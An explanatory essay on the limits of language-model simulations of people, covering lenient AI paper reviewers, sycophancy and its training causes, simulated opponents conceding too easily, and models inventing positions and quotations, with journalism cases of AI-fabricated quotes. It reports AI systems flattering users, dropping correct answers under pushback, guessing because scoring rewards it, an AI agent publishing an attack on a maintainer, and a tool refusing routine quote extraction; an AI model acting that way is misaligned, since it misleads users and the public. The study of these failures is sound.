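The models' scores are less trustworthy than their criticisms, partly because many models are too generous. In Fichtl and colleagues' ICLR sample, the human referees gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and the two open models gave 7.9. Llama's praise was also formulaic, with phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of its 50 reviews. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini inflated the ratings of weaker papers in particular. The written criticism can also be too uniform. Human referees find more weaknesses in worse papers, but according to *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025), generated reviews changed little with a paper's quality.

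Newer models differ in how lenient they are. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and their average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43. Claude Haiku recommended at least a weak accept for 7% of the papers, and Gemini Flash did so for 96%. An 8 from a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what that model gives other papers.

The wording of the request also affects the review. GPT-5-mini's reviews were highly sensitive to the instructions it received. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, four of the five models (all but GPT-5.6 Sol) gave the same paper a higher rating when the prompt described its author as more reputable. An author who mentions her prizes may therefore get a better score from a model than from referees who don't know who she is. It is safer to give the model the paper without a name and ask for the strongest reasons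 to reject it, although that request may also produce objections no referee would make.

The paper's own wording can have a similar effect. *Style over Substance?* (2026) describes an experiment in which papers were rewritten in more confident language without changing their content. Model reviewers preferred the confident versions, often by enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. This can mislead authors who revise a paper until a simulated referee likes it. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reports that asking a model to anticipate criticism can change the claims in a text, and that a model reviewer may then prefer the new version even though the evidence is no better. Before submitting such a revision, the author should check that the paper still claims what she meant it to.

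## How a simulated person gives way to the user

Language models tend to agree with their users, and the characters they play may do the same. This may explain both why simulated referees are lenient and why simulated debaters soften with every round. Most measurements of this tendency, known as sycophancy, come from ordinary chats in which the model answers as an assistant. They show that the tendency exists, but not how much of it remains when the model plays someone else.

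### Why models learn to agree

Late in training, developers often have people compare two replies and pick the better one. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to favour agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that this training increases sycophancy when agreeing replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies the language model already produces.

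*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) provided early evidence that people prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, all else equal. Sharma and colleagues described pairs of replies in Anthropic's preference data by 23 features and used a statistical model to find which features predicted people's choices.

Later work has found a weaker and less consistent preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines the same data and two other collections, and finds that the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, however, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Preference data can also pass on sycophancy without containing obvious examples of it. In an experiment from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference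 Optimization* (2026), the preferred replies agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%), yet the model trained on them still picked up sycophancy.

Human approval may not be the main cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. The ranges below cover all three models.

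| Test | After pre-training | After imitating sample dialogues | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pushback | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |
| Agrees with an opinion the user has stated | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before the models were trained on people's preferences. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by about 4 points on average. These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, but a larger one gave a different result. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measured how much more often a model endorses a choice once the user says she has settled on it. In OLMo 3.1 32B, preference training increased that effect from 19 points to 42. Models probably do learn some agreement from preference training, but fixing only that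 stage would leave a lot of it in place.

### How often do current models give way?

The first row of the table uses SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues. Models answer a mathematical or medical question and then face objections that start with a simple contradiction and end with a citation. According to a summary in *PARROT* (2025), the study's headline figure of about 58% includes all changed answers, most of which went from wrong to right. The rates of 43% to 68% in the table include only changes from right to wrong.

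Users can get a model to give way without a good argument. In tests of models that process images as well as text, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that simply asserting a wrong answer led models to adopt it 58% of the time on average. Appeals to authority (45%) and to what other people thought (40%) were less effective.

The best evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from longer conversations. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026), a simulated user sent five messages to each of eight models, pressing for a conclusion the evidence didn't support. For example, a team lead might want the model to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. Grok 4.6 failed in 26% of the 390 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra in 27% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%. About a third of the failures were severe, and 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of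 them.

The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position when the user merely insisted, which happened in a third of the scenarios on average. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a particular model fail, kept that one.

Agreement about people's conduct is harder to measure, because there is no set of correct answers to check against. *ELEPHANT* (2025), the source of the table's last row, defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image. Some of its questions come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they behaved badly, including some people the community judged to be in the wrong. But its scores also count sympathy and indirect advice as sycophancy, so the 74–87% in the table is not the share of bad conduct that models approved.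 Pulipaka and colleagues object that this scoring can penalise a model for being kind to someone who deserves it.

In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) avoid this problem by asking only for a verdict. They took posts from the same forum and added a remark suggesting that the author either was or was not in the wrong. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of a ratio: how often the model gives the verdict "in the wrong" when the remark suggests it, divided by how often it does so when the remark suggests the opposite. Zero means the remark had no effect. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which corresponds to giving the verdict 3.3 times as often when the remark suggested it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or 1.3 times as often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ranked least sycophantic in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026). In that study, many models validated users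 more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work.

### When the user describes the opponent

Sycophancy of this kind could distort a simulated person before the conversation starts, because the user often writes the persona. If a campaign manager describes a rival as a bully who cares only about his donors, the model will probably play him that way. Strictly speaking, the model is following instructions rather than flattering her. But its answers reflect her own opinion of the rival, and she may take them as confirmation.

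In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from answers to a 2020 American election survey. Respondents had rated parties, politicians and groups from 0 to 100. A rating of 90 or more became a line such as "You love scientists", and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate" followed by the name. The simulated respondents rated their own party and the other one 15 points further apart than the real respondents did. When the researchers deleted the love and hate lines, the gap shrank to match the real respondents'.

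Those lines came from the respondents' own ratings, and they still distorted the result. A rival's description would presumably distort it more, but nobody seems to have compared personas written by a person's friends and enemies. That part is an inference. (The main results come from GPT-4o mini. Three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini, gave consistent ones.)

### When the opponent concedes

Role-play experiments have tested concessions more directly, and some compare the simulated person with a real one. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change their minds. Eight models played the person who wrote the post and judged whether each reply had changed their view. The replies came in 3,016 pairs, each with one reply that had changed the real poster's mind and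 one that had not.

The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, while guessing would have misjudged about half. Four models made their simulated posters too easy to persuade, including GPT-5.5, which matched the real posters best. Three made them too stubborn, and one was balanced. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the arguments that had failed to persuade the real posters, while GLM-4.7 rejected about six in ten of those that had succeeded.

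The models also responded to different arguments than the real posters did. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade the real posters and less likely to persuade the simulated ones. A debater who rehearses against a simulated opponent could therefore drop an argument that would have persuaded the real one. Unlike most politicians, though, the forum's users have invited others to change their minds.

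*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied people who never meant to be persuaded, which makes them a better model for a politician. A Chinese matchmaking service had used an AI sales agent in 2,790 conversations with real customers, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a model each conversation up to a certain point, along with the customer's profile, and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages.

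For customers who went on to pay, the simulation was almost exactly right about how close they were to buying. For those who didn't, it was too optimistic:

| Messages from customers who never paid | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Weighing the purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% |

The simulated customers kept asking about the price when the real ones said they were busy and stopped replying, but they didn't make purchases that the real ones hadn't made. A lobbyist who practises on a simulated senator may likewise find that the senator is always interested and never leaves for another meeting.

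*Ψ-Bench* (2026), however, describes an experiment in which the same AI persuader debated real people and simulated versions built from their profiles. A judge model gave the persuader comparable scores against both. This suggests that simulated opponents need not give way too easily on average, but similar averages do not show that they conceded on the same points as the people they imitated.

### When the question reveals the hoped-for answer

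A user can also influence the reply without describing the opponent or arguing with him. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary chat. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy a home. Models endorsed a given option 48% of the time when the user stated no preference. When she said she had settled on that option, endorsement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

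Newer models have become less likely to agree with one obvious form of leading question. Many recent models agreed less often when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when she asked neutrally. But this seems to be a response to the wording rather than to pressure in general. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often with "right?" and 48 points more often when the user said that she had made up her mind. Nearly all the models also agreed more when the sentence ended in "maybe?" than when it ended in "right?", so a user who sounds unsure may get more agreement than one who is obviously seeking it.

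A user's credentials seem to sway a model less than her opinion does. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that stating an opinion drove sycophancy in its experiments, while claiming expertise had a negligible effect. Leaving "I think rates are too high" out of a question to a simulated central banker may therefore reduce sycophancy more than leaving out "as an economist".

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) is the closest test in role-play. It tested 13 small open models playing 275 invented characters, who responded to opinions followed by questions such as "Don't you agree?". In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed more, but the characters on average agreed less than the model did as an ordinary assistant. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.36 as an assistant to 0.05 in character.

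Playing a character may thus protect against some sycophancy, but this is uncertain because every question in the study was leading. A confrontational critic might have rejected the same opinions if asked neutrally, in which case the low scores would reflect the character's views rather than resistance to the user. Estimates of how much a leading question moves a simulated official still rely mostly on evidence from ordinary chat.

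### One question from three people

A user can measure the effect on her own simulation. Suppose she wants to know if a city's transport commissioner will make a trial of bus lanes permanent. She asks the simulated commissioner, "Will you keep the bus lanes after the trial ends in June?" She asks it in three versions, 20 times each, always in a new conversation and with the same persona. The results here are invented:

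| Who is asking | Sentence added before the question | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral user | None | 12 of 20 |
| Supporter | "I think the bus lanes have been a success." | 17 of 20 |
| Critic | "I think the bus lanes have been a failure." | 6 of 20 |

The real commissioner doesn't know that the user exists, and her plans for June are the same in all three rows, so the difference between 17 and 6 measures only the effect of the framing. The simulation is 2.8 times as likely to say yes to a supporter as to a critic (0.85 versus 0.30). On the scale used by Bhalla and Gligorić, the score is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, or 0.45.

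The neutral answer isn't necessarily the true one, because it depends on the wording. When Parikh tried three neutral wordings of the same decisions, the models' average rates of agreement were 31%, 48% and 71%. Comparing the supporter directly with the critic avoids having to choose a neutral wording. With 20 runs each, a difference of three or four answers could easily be due to chance. Finding no difference would show only that the simulation is stable, since a simulated commissioner who says yes to everyone passes the test even if the real one intends to say no.

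The question should be about a decision, because real officials adjust their words to their audience. The commissioner might tell a supporter that she is delighted with the trial and tell a critic that she is listening to concerns, while planning to do the same thing either way. A user who wants to predict how the commissioner will answer a hostile journalist should describe the journalist as part of the scene and keep their own opinion out of the prompt.

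It is also worth varying how confidently the supporter and the critic speak. Bhalla and Gligorić found that models generally gave way more when the user sounded certain, but Parikh's models gave way more to "maybe?" than to "right?". *SyPS* (2026) offers ready-made versions, including one in which the user is completely sure of her approach and one in which she pleads for reassurance. No published study appears to have run such a test on a simulated official.

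### Harsher opponents are not more accurate

If a simulated opponent gives in too easily, the user can tell it to be difficult. Chen tried something close to this with the simulated customers, by telling the model that they might be uninterested, impatient or unwilling to reply. The average error fell to about a fifth of its previous size, but the difference between the errors for buyers and non-buyers hardly shrank. The instruction had made all the simulated customers more reluctant, so the simulation was now wrong about the customers who did want to buy.

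An instruction to disagree has the same weakness, because it specifies how hostile the model should be but not what this particular opponent would object to. Zhang and colleagues told some of their simulated justices to nitpick a lawyer's logic, but still list sycophancy as one of the simulators' significant shortcomings.

Models also exaggerate without any instruction to be hostile. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,186 real X users during the 2024 American election and had each simulation reply to posts that the real user had answered. Some simulations received only the user's political leaning, while others received the user's biography and a sample of past posts.

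The richer personas were more consistent but also more extreme. When DeepSeek played Republicans, the share of replies with a Republican slant rose from about 45% to 95% once it had their past posts. For users with no clear leaning, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The simulations overused partisan hashtags and emotional language, and their replies became more toxic. They caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the results suggest that more material doesn't always make a persona more faithful.

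The simulated survey respondents had a similar problem. With full personas, every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the simulated Republicans described Democrats the same way. Deleting the love and hate lines had corrected the party ratings, but it did not change these judgements. They softened only when Michailidis and colleagues also deleted the line stating the person's party. Once other measures came close to real behaviour, the party ratings had become too mild, so no version of the persona was accurate on every measure.

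Michailidis and colleagues suggest that surveys record people's opinions but not how much they care about them. A respondent may rate a party at 5 out of 100 and then not think about it for a month. In a persona, that rating becomes a permanent instruction. Adding harmless details doesn't seem to weaken its effect, since telling the simulated respondents that they loved or hated soccer left their political polarisation unchanged. Interviews might work better because people mostly bring up what matters to them.

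### Which remedies work?

The easiest remedy is for the user to leave her own preference out of the question. Parikh's result suggests how much this might help, since stating a preference raised agreement by 24 points. It works only if the rest of the prompt doesn't reveal her preference, as a file called "why the bus lanes must go" probably would.

Another approach is to ask about the person in the third person, so that "Will you keep the bus lanes?" becomes "Would the commissioner keep the bus lanes?" Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested this on simulated survey respondents in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, though they studied a slightly different problem, that simulated people give too many socially approved answers. Third-person questions reduced the gap between simulated and real answers by about a fifth for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, but made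 no reliable difference for Llama 3.1 70B. Asking for sincerity and promising not to judge the answers didn't help, and with GPT-4.1 mini it widened the gap by a third.

In the ChangeMyView experiment, switching from playing the poster to predicting what the poster would do made all eight models harder to persuade. That should help when a simulated opponent concedes too readily, but it may make things worse with models that were already too stubborn.

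Asking the model to consider both outcomes reduced the effect of the user's framing the most. Bhalla and Gligorić gave models ten worked examples in which the reasoning identifies what the user seems to believe, considers the answer if she had suggested the opposite, and then reaches a conclusion. On contested yes-or-no questions, Claude Opus 4.6's score for strongly worded remarks fell from 1.40 to 0.02. A score of 1.40 means the model said yes 25 times as often when nudged towards yes as when nudged towards no, and a score near 0 means it said yes about equally often either way. Adding "Do not be sycophantic" was much less reliable and made some models worse.

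Longer instructions can reduce failures, but they can also make a model colder. When Pulipaka and colleagues told their eight models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. But Gemini also ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings in 42% of the scenarios designed to test this, up from 5.5%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided the coldness and left Gemini with a failure rate of 25%. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

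These last two remedies come from ordinary chat, and nobody has shown that they make a simulated official more accurate. A user could adapt the first by asking for the commissioner's best reasons to keep the bus lanes and her best reasons to remove them before asking what she will do. The user would then need to repeat the supporter and critic versions, because the remedy has gone too far if the simulated commissioner now says yes to critics and no to supporters. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to lean away from the user's suggestion on these questions, leaned further away after the worked examples.

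## Why models supply positions and quotations that no record supports

A simulated transport commissioner may give supporters and critics the same answer even though the model invented it. Suppose a user asks her about cargo bikes, on which the real commissioner has never commented. The model will probably still produce a firm view, with two reasons and a phrase in her style. This is over-completion, which means giving a complete and definite answer when the available evidence supports only a partial one or none.

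"Over-completion" is not a standard term. Most of the relevant research appears under "hallucination", "confabulation", or "abstention" (declining to answer, which the model should have done instead). A hallucination is usually a plausible but false statement, whereas an over-complete answer goes beyond the evidence and can still turn out to be right. The difference matters for forecasts because users have to decide whether to rely on them before anyone knows if they are true.

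Over-completion also differs from sycophancy, because a model can invent a position that nobody hoped for. For example, it still gives an answer about cargo bikes to a user who has no opinion about them.

### Why guessing pays

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from anything else it has learned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because when many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear at all. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

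A politician's position is easier to guess than her birthday, because her party and her other opinions are clues. These clues make a model's guesses more accurate, but they also make its wrong guesses more believable. For example, few readers would question a false claim that a Green commissioner supports cargo bikes.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score than abstaining, however small the chance of being right. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other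 gave only partial credit.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 − 0.7*k* on average. This falls to zero when *k* is 3/7, or about 0.43, and with any larger penalty the model does better to abstain. More generally, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *t*. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

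The same arithmetic applies to a test of simulated people. Suppose researchers ask two simulations of a minister the same 100 questions, which the real minister later answers. Her record covers 60 of them, and each simulation gets 54 of those right and 6 wrong. On the remaining 40, one simulation guesses and is right 30% of the time, while the other abstains.

| | Always answers | Abstains without a record |
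|---|---|---|
| Right | 66 | 54 |
| Wrong | 34 | 6 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Score with no penalty | 66 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3/7 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 32 | 48 |

A developer who looked only at the share of correct answers would choose the simulation that always answers, although it makes almost six times as many false claims about the minister.

Kalai and colleagues show convincingly that this kind of scoring rewards guessing, but they don't show how much of the guessing in current models it explains. Human raters may be another cause. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate replies during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. This preference would also affect answers to questions about people's opinions, which often have no correct answer to score. Developers evidently have a lot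 of freedom to resist the incentive to guess, because those who compete on the same public tests produce models that differ enormously in how often they guess.

### From 4% to 92%

The best evidence of these differences comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without searching the web, and the researchers instruct them to answer only if they are confident. A wrong answer loses one point, so guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

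The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it abstained on or got partly right. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30 has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%.

| Model and reasoning effort | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | September 2026 | 92% |
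| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | September 2026 | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October 2026 | 4% |

The September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), the October ones from the firm's article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the November one from its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The rise from 51% to 59% between the two Astra models may not mean much, because the firm updated the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy.

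Like the choice of model, the amount of reasoning a user allows can matter. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's results page, lists a rate of only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has a rate of 8%. A knowledgeable model can also guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score, answering 79% of questions correctly, with a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it must answer about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not answer correctly.

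When Fable simulates a famous president, its knowledge probably matters more than its tendency to guess, since it will have read thousands of his statements. For a transport commissioner whose views appear in a few council minutes, most questions fall outside what the model knows, so how it responds when it doesn't know matters more. A user might then prefer a model that knows less but abstains more readily. This assumes that models behave the same way when they play a person, which AA-Omniscience doesn't test, because its questions are all factual and the models answer as themselves.

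### What a role does to "I don't know"

A role instruction is likely to make abstention rarer, because the model is told to say what the commissioner would say, and a real commissioner asked about cargo bikes would say something. An assistant could sensibly answer that the record does not show the commissioner's view, but that answer makes no sense in the commissioner's own voice, so a model that follows the instruction well will avoid it.

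The task often requires an answer, so the model can't abstain. The simulated justices had to produce the next question, and the simulated finance chiefs had to give a number. The model gave nearly identical scores to executives with no past answers, and those scores looked just as definite as the ones based on many past answers.

The simulated *Question Time* panellists sometimes answered questions that the real ones had avoided, which may be a sign of over-completion. But the prompt asked for about 200 words, which may partly explain this, and a panellist who dodges a question on television may still have a clear view on it.

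When a simulated commissioner does say "I don't know", the model may be predicting that the real commissioner would say she hasn't decided, which could be a very good forecast. Or it may lack the evidence to predict what she would say. A user who can't tell which is meant might report that the commissioner is undecided when the model only lacked evidence. A model that lacks evidence should drop the role before saying so, for example by answering in the third person that her record contains nothing on the subject.

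Expressions of confidence are ambiguous in the same way. A simulated commissioner may say she will "absolutely" keep the bus lanes because the real commissioner talks like that, so the word doesn't indicate how likely the forecast is to be right. Likewise, the confidence that simulated Federal Reserve officials stated was not an estimate of the chance that the real official held the same opinion.

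To get such an estimate, the user has to ask the model, outside the role, how likely the real commissioner is to keep the lanes. The answer is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the forecasts it makes at 80% come true. Training can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pre-training but not after reinforcement learning. Newer models may well be better calibrated than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but facts in a multiple-choice test are also easier to check than other people's intentions. The only way to find out whether a model is calibrated about a particular official is to keep a list of its forecasts and compare them with what she does.

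Users can also test whether the role makes a model less likely to abstain. They could ask about ten invented proposals, such as a tunnel or a bylaw, and ten real ones on which the commissioner's position is on record. The model would answer all twenty in the role and then again as an assistant predicting her position. If the simulated commissioner has firm opinions on the invented tunnel, the model is making up her position, but it is fine for her to say she has never heard of it. The real proposals are needed because a model that always abstained would otherwise get a perfect score.

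### How a summary became a quotation

An invented position does little harm while everyone knows a model produced it. It becomes harmful when someone publishes it as a statement the person made. The best-documented cases come from journalism, because news organisations publish corrections. None of the three reporters below is known to have asked a model to simulate anyone. They were using AI tools to handle other people's words, and words the tools had generated ended up in print.

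On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. He had rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent, and an article attacking him by name had then appeared on the agent's website. The Ars story attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog, including a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that this warning was not on the blog, and that Shambaugh said he had never spoken to Ars Technica.

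*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases, quotes a statement by Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters. Edwards said he was ill and in a hurry when he tried an AI tool that was supposed to extract exact quotations from the blog. The tool refused, apparently because the post described harassment. He pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words ended up in his notes. He did not check the notes against the blog before using them.

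ChatGPT's text was recognisable as a model's output in the chat window, but in the notes it looked like something Shambaugh had written, and nothing in the later steps could show otherwise. The site removed the story, and on 15 February its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool".

In a New York Times article of 14 April 2026, there may never have been a label to lose. The article quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, on members of parliament who had switched parties. According to the correction, which the newspaper added on 1 May, the remark was a summary of his views that the AI tool had "rendered as a quotation". The reporter should have checked it, the correction said. The newspaper replaced it with a passage from a real speech, so it is possible to compare the two:

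| | Published quotation | Actual statement |
|---|---|---|
| General stance | Against members who switch parties | Against members who switch parties |
| What should happen | The members should resign at once and run in a by-election | Constituents should be able to petition to remove them |
| Wording | "turncoats" | "switches parties" |
| Occasion | A speech in March | A speech in April |

The quotation matched Poilievre's general stance, which is probably one reason nobody who read it before publication caught the error. But in the quotation he demanded immediate resignations, while in the speech he proposed a new power for voters. The sentence would have misled readers about his policy even if the newspaper had presented it as a paraphrase.

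The third case is the purest example of over-completion, because the tool had nothing to summarise. In May 2026 the Danish newspaper Berlingske published an article on protecting drinking water. Part of it came from an AI tool that was meant to summarise experts' comments from an earlier Berlingske article, but nobody had given the tool that article. It should have reported that the article was missing, but it produced comments instead. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) reports that the published article contained invented quotations, passages and people. Sycophancy is an unlikely explanation, because nobody involved had any apparent reason to want the comments to express a particular opinion.

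Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, apologised in August 2025 for using a quotation fabricated by AI in a speech (OECD, *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology*, 2025).

A simulated actor attributes invented words to a real person every time it works as intended, whereas a summarising tool does so only when it goes wrong. The simulated actor's reply is already in the first person and in something like the person's style, so an employee can create a false quotation just by copying one sentence from a simulated chief executive into an email. Even people who know the executive's views may not suspect it, because readers' sense that someone could have said something is a poor guide to whether they did.

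### Finding the source of every statement

The most direct safeguard is to require a source for every statement attributed to a person, and to have somebody find the words in that source. This would have kept the quotations out of all three publications. Shambaugh's blog post was public, and searching it for a few words of the quoted sentence would have taken less than a minute.

Ordinary editing is a poor way to catch unsupported quotations. Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth, *The Future of Truth*, went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. After it came out in May 2026, 26 of its quotations turned out to be faulty, as Rosenbaum (2026) acknowledges in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*. He says the editors caught dead links and quotations without a source, but "some of the errors that read cleanly survived". Editors are good at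 noticing sentences that sound wrong, but they can miss a language model's errors because the model is good at writing sentences that sound right.

Rosenbaum also writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. A quotation can therefore be accurate when it is checked and inaccurate by publication, so the last check has to come after the last use of AI. He disclosed in the acknowledgements that he had used AI, but readers can't tell from a general disclosure which sentences AI affected.

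Checking each source works much better than reading for plausibility. Menno van den Bos, a journalist writing for the Dutch newspaper NRC, went through 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland. Fifteen contained quotations he could not verify, according to Tobitt. Vandermeersch, who once edited NRC, admitted he had relied on AI summaries of reports and attributed words to people who had not said them. At Berlingske, an outside consultant examined the suspended journalist's other articles since the start of the year and found small mistakes in four of them, none of which involved AI.

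These cases show that a determined checker can find invented quotations, but not how many a checker would miss. They were also found because somebody was suspicious, so we can infer little from them about how common the problem is.

A source supplied by the model isn't enough, because the model can invent that too. Rosenbaum's early searches with AI produced web addresses that led nowhere and false document identifiers. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which giving a model access to search reduced hallucinations, but they point out that the incentive to guess remains whenever the search finds nothing useful. The Berlingske case shows that a missing document can be more dangerous than a misleading one.

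A tool for exact quotations would be safer if it could only display passages from the commissioner's stored speeches. It could not invent a quotation, though it could still show one out of context. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program which answers only from a fixed database, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The quotation tool could not predict her view of cargo bikes, however, so a user who wants both quotations and predictions could have one window for what she said and another for what the model predicts she would say.

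### Marking quotations, inferences and forecasts

When both kinds of material have to appear in one document, the writer can mark each statement separately. A briefing on the invented commissioner might contain these lines:

| Marking | Statement | What must accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "We will look at the figures in June." | The meeting, the date and a link to the recording |
| Inference | She has supported every bus lane scheme since 2024, so she probably favours them in general | The list of votes |
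| Forecast | The model predicts that she will keep the trial lanes (70%) | The model, the date and the question |

Simulated replies should be labeled as predictions within the sentence. A warning at the top of the page that "these replies are simulated" is lost as soon as someone copies a line into another document, much as the distinction between ChatGPT's words and Shambaugh's was lost in Edwards's notes. Readers can still recognize "The model predicts that she will keep the lanes" as a forecast after it is copied, but not "I will keep the lanes." Tools for simulating people could offer to export replies only in the third person.

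A statement can be correctly labelled as a paraphrase and still be wrong. Vandermeersch said afterwards that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. That would have been more honest about their form, but a paraphrase also claims that the person expressed the view, so it needs a source as much as a quotation does. In the Poilievre case, the error included the policy itself, so labelling the statement a paraphrase would not have corrected it.

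Written rules don't seem reliable. Ars Technica already prohibited unlabelled AI-generated material, and Berlingske already required a journalist to process whatever came out of an AI tool, but both rules failed because somebody was in a hurry or trusted the tool. Ars Technica has since adopted a stricter rule that bars its reporters from using AI to extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. This is easier to follow than a rule about labels because it removes the step at which the label gets lost. However, it also stops reporters from using AI for a useful task, and an organisation that simulates people on purpose can't adopt it in full.

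### Permission to abstain

Another remedy is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. This is easy to try, but how well it works depends heavily on the model. In the AA-Omniscience test, all the models were told that they could decline and that a wrong answer was worse than none. Gemini 4 Argon still gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 92%, so some models keep guessing despite the instruction. We can't tell how much the instruction helped either model, because the test doesn't include a version without it.

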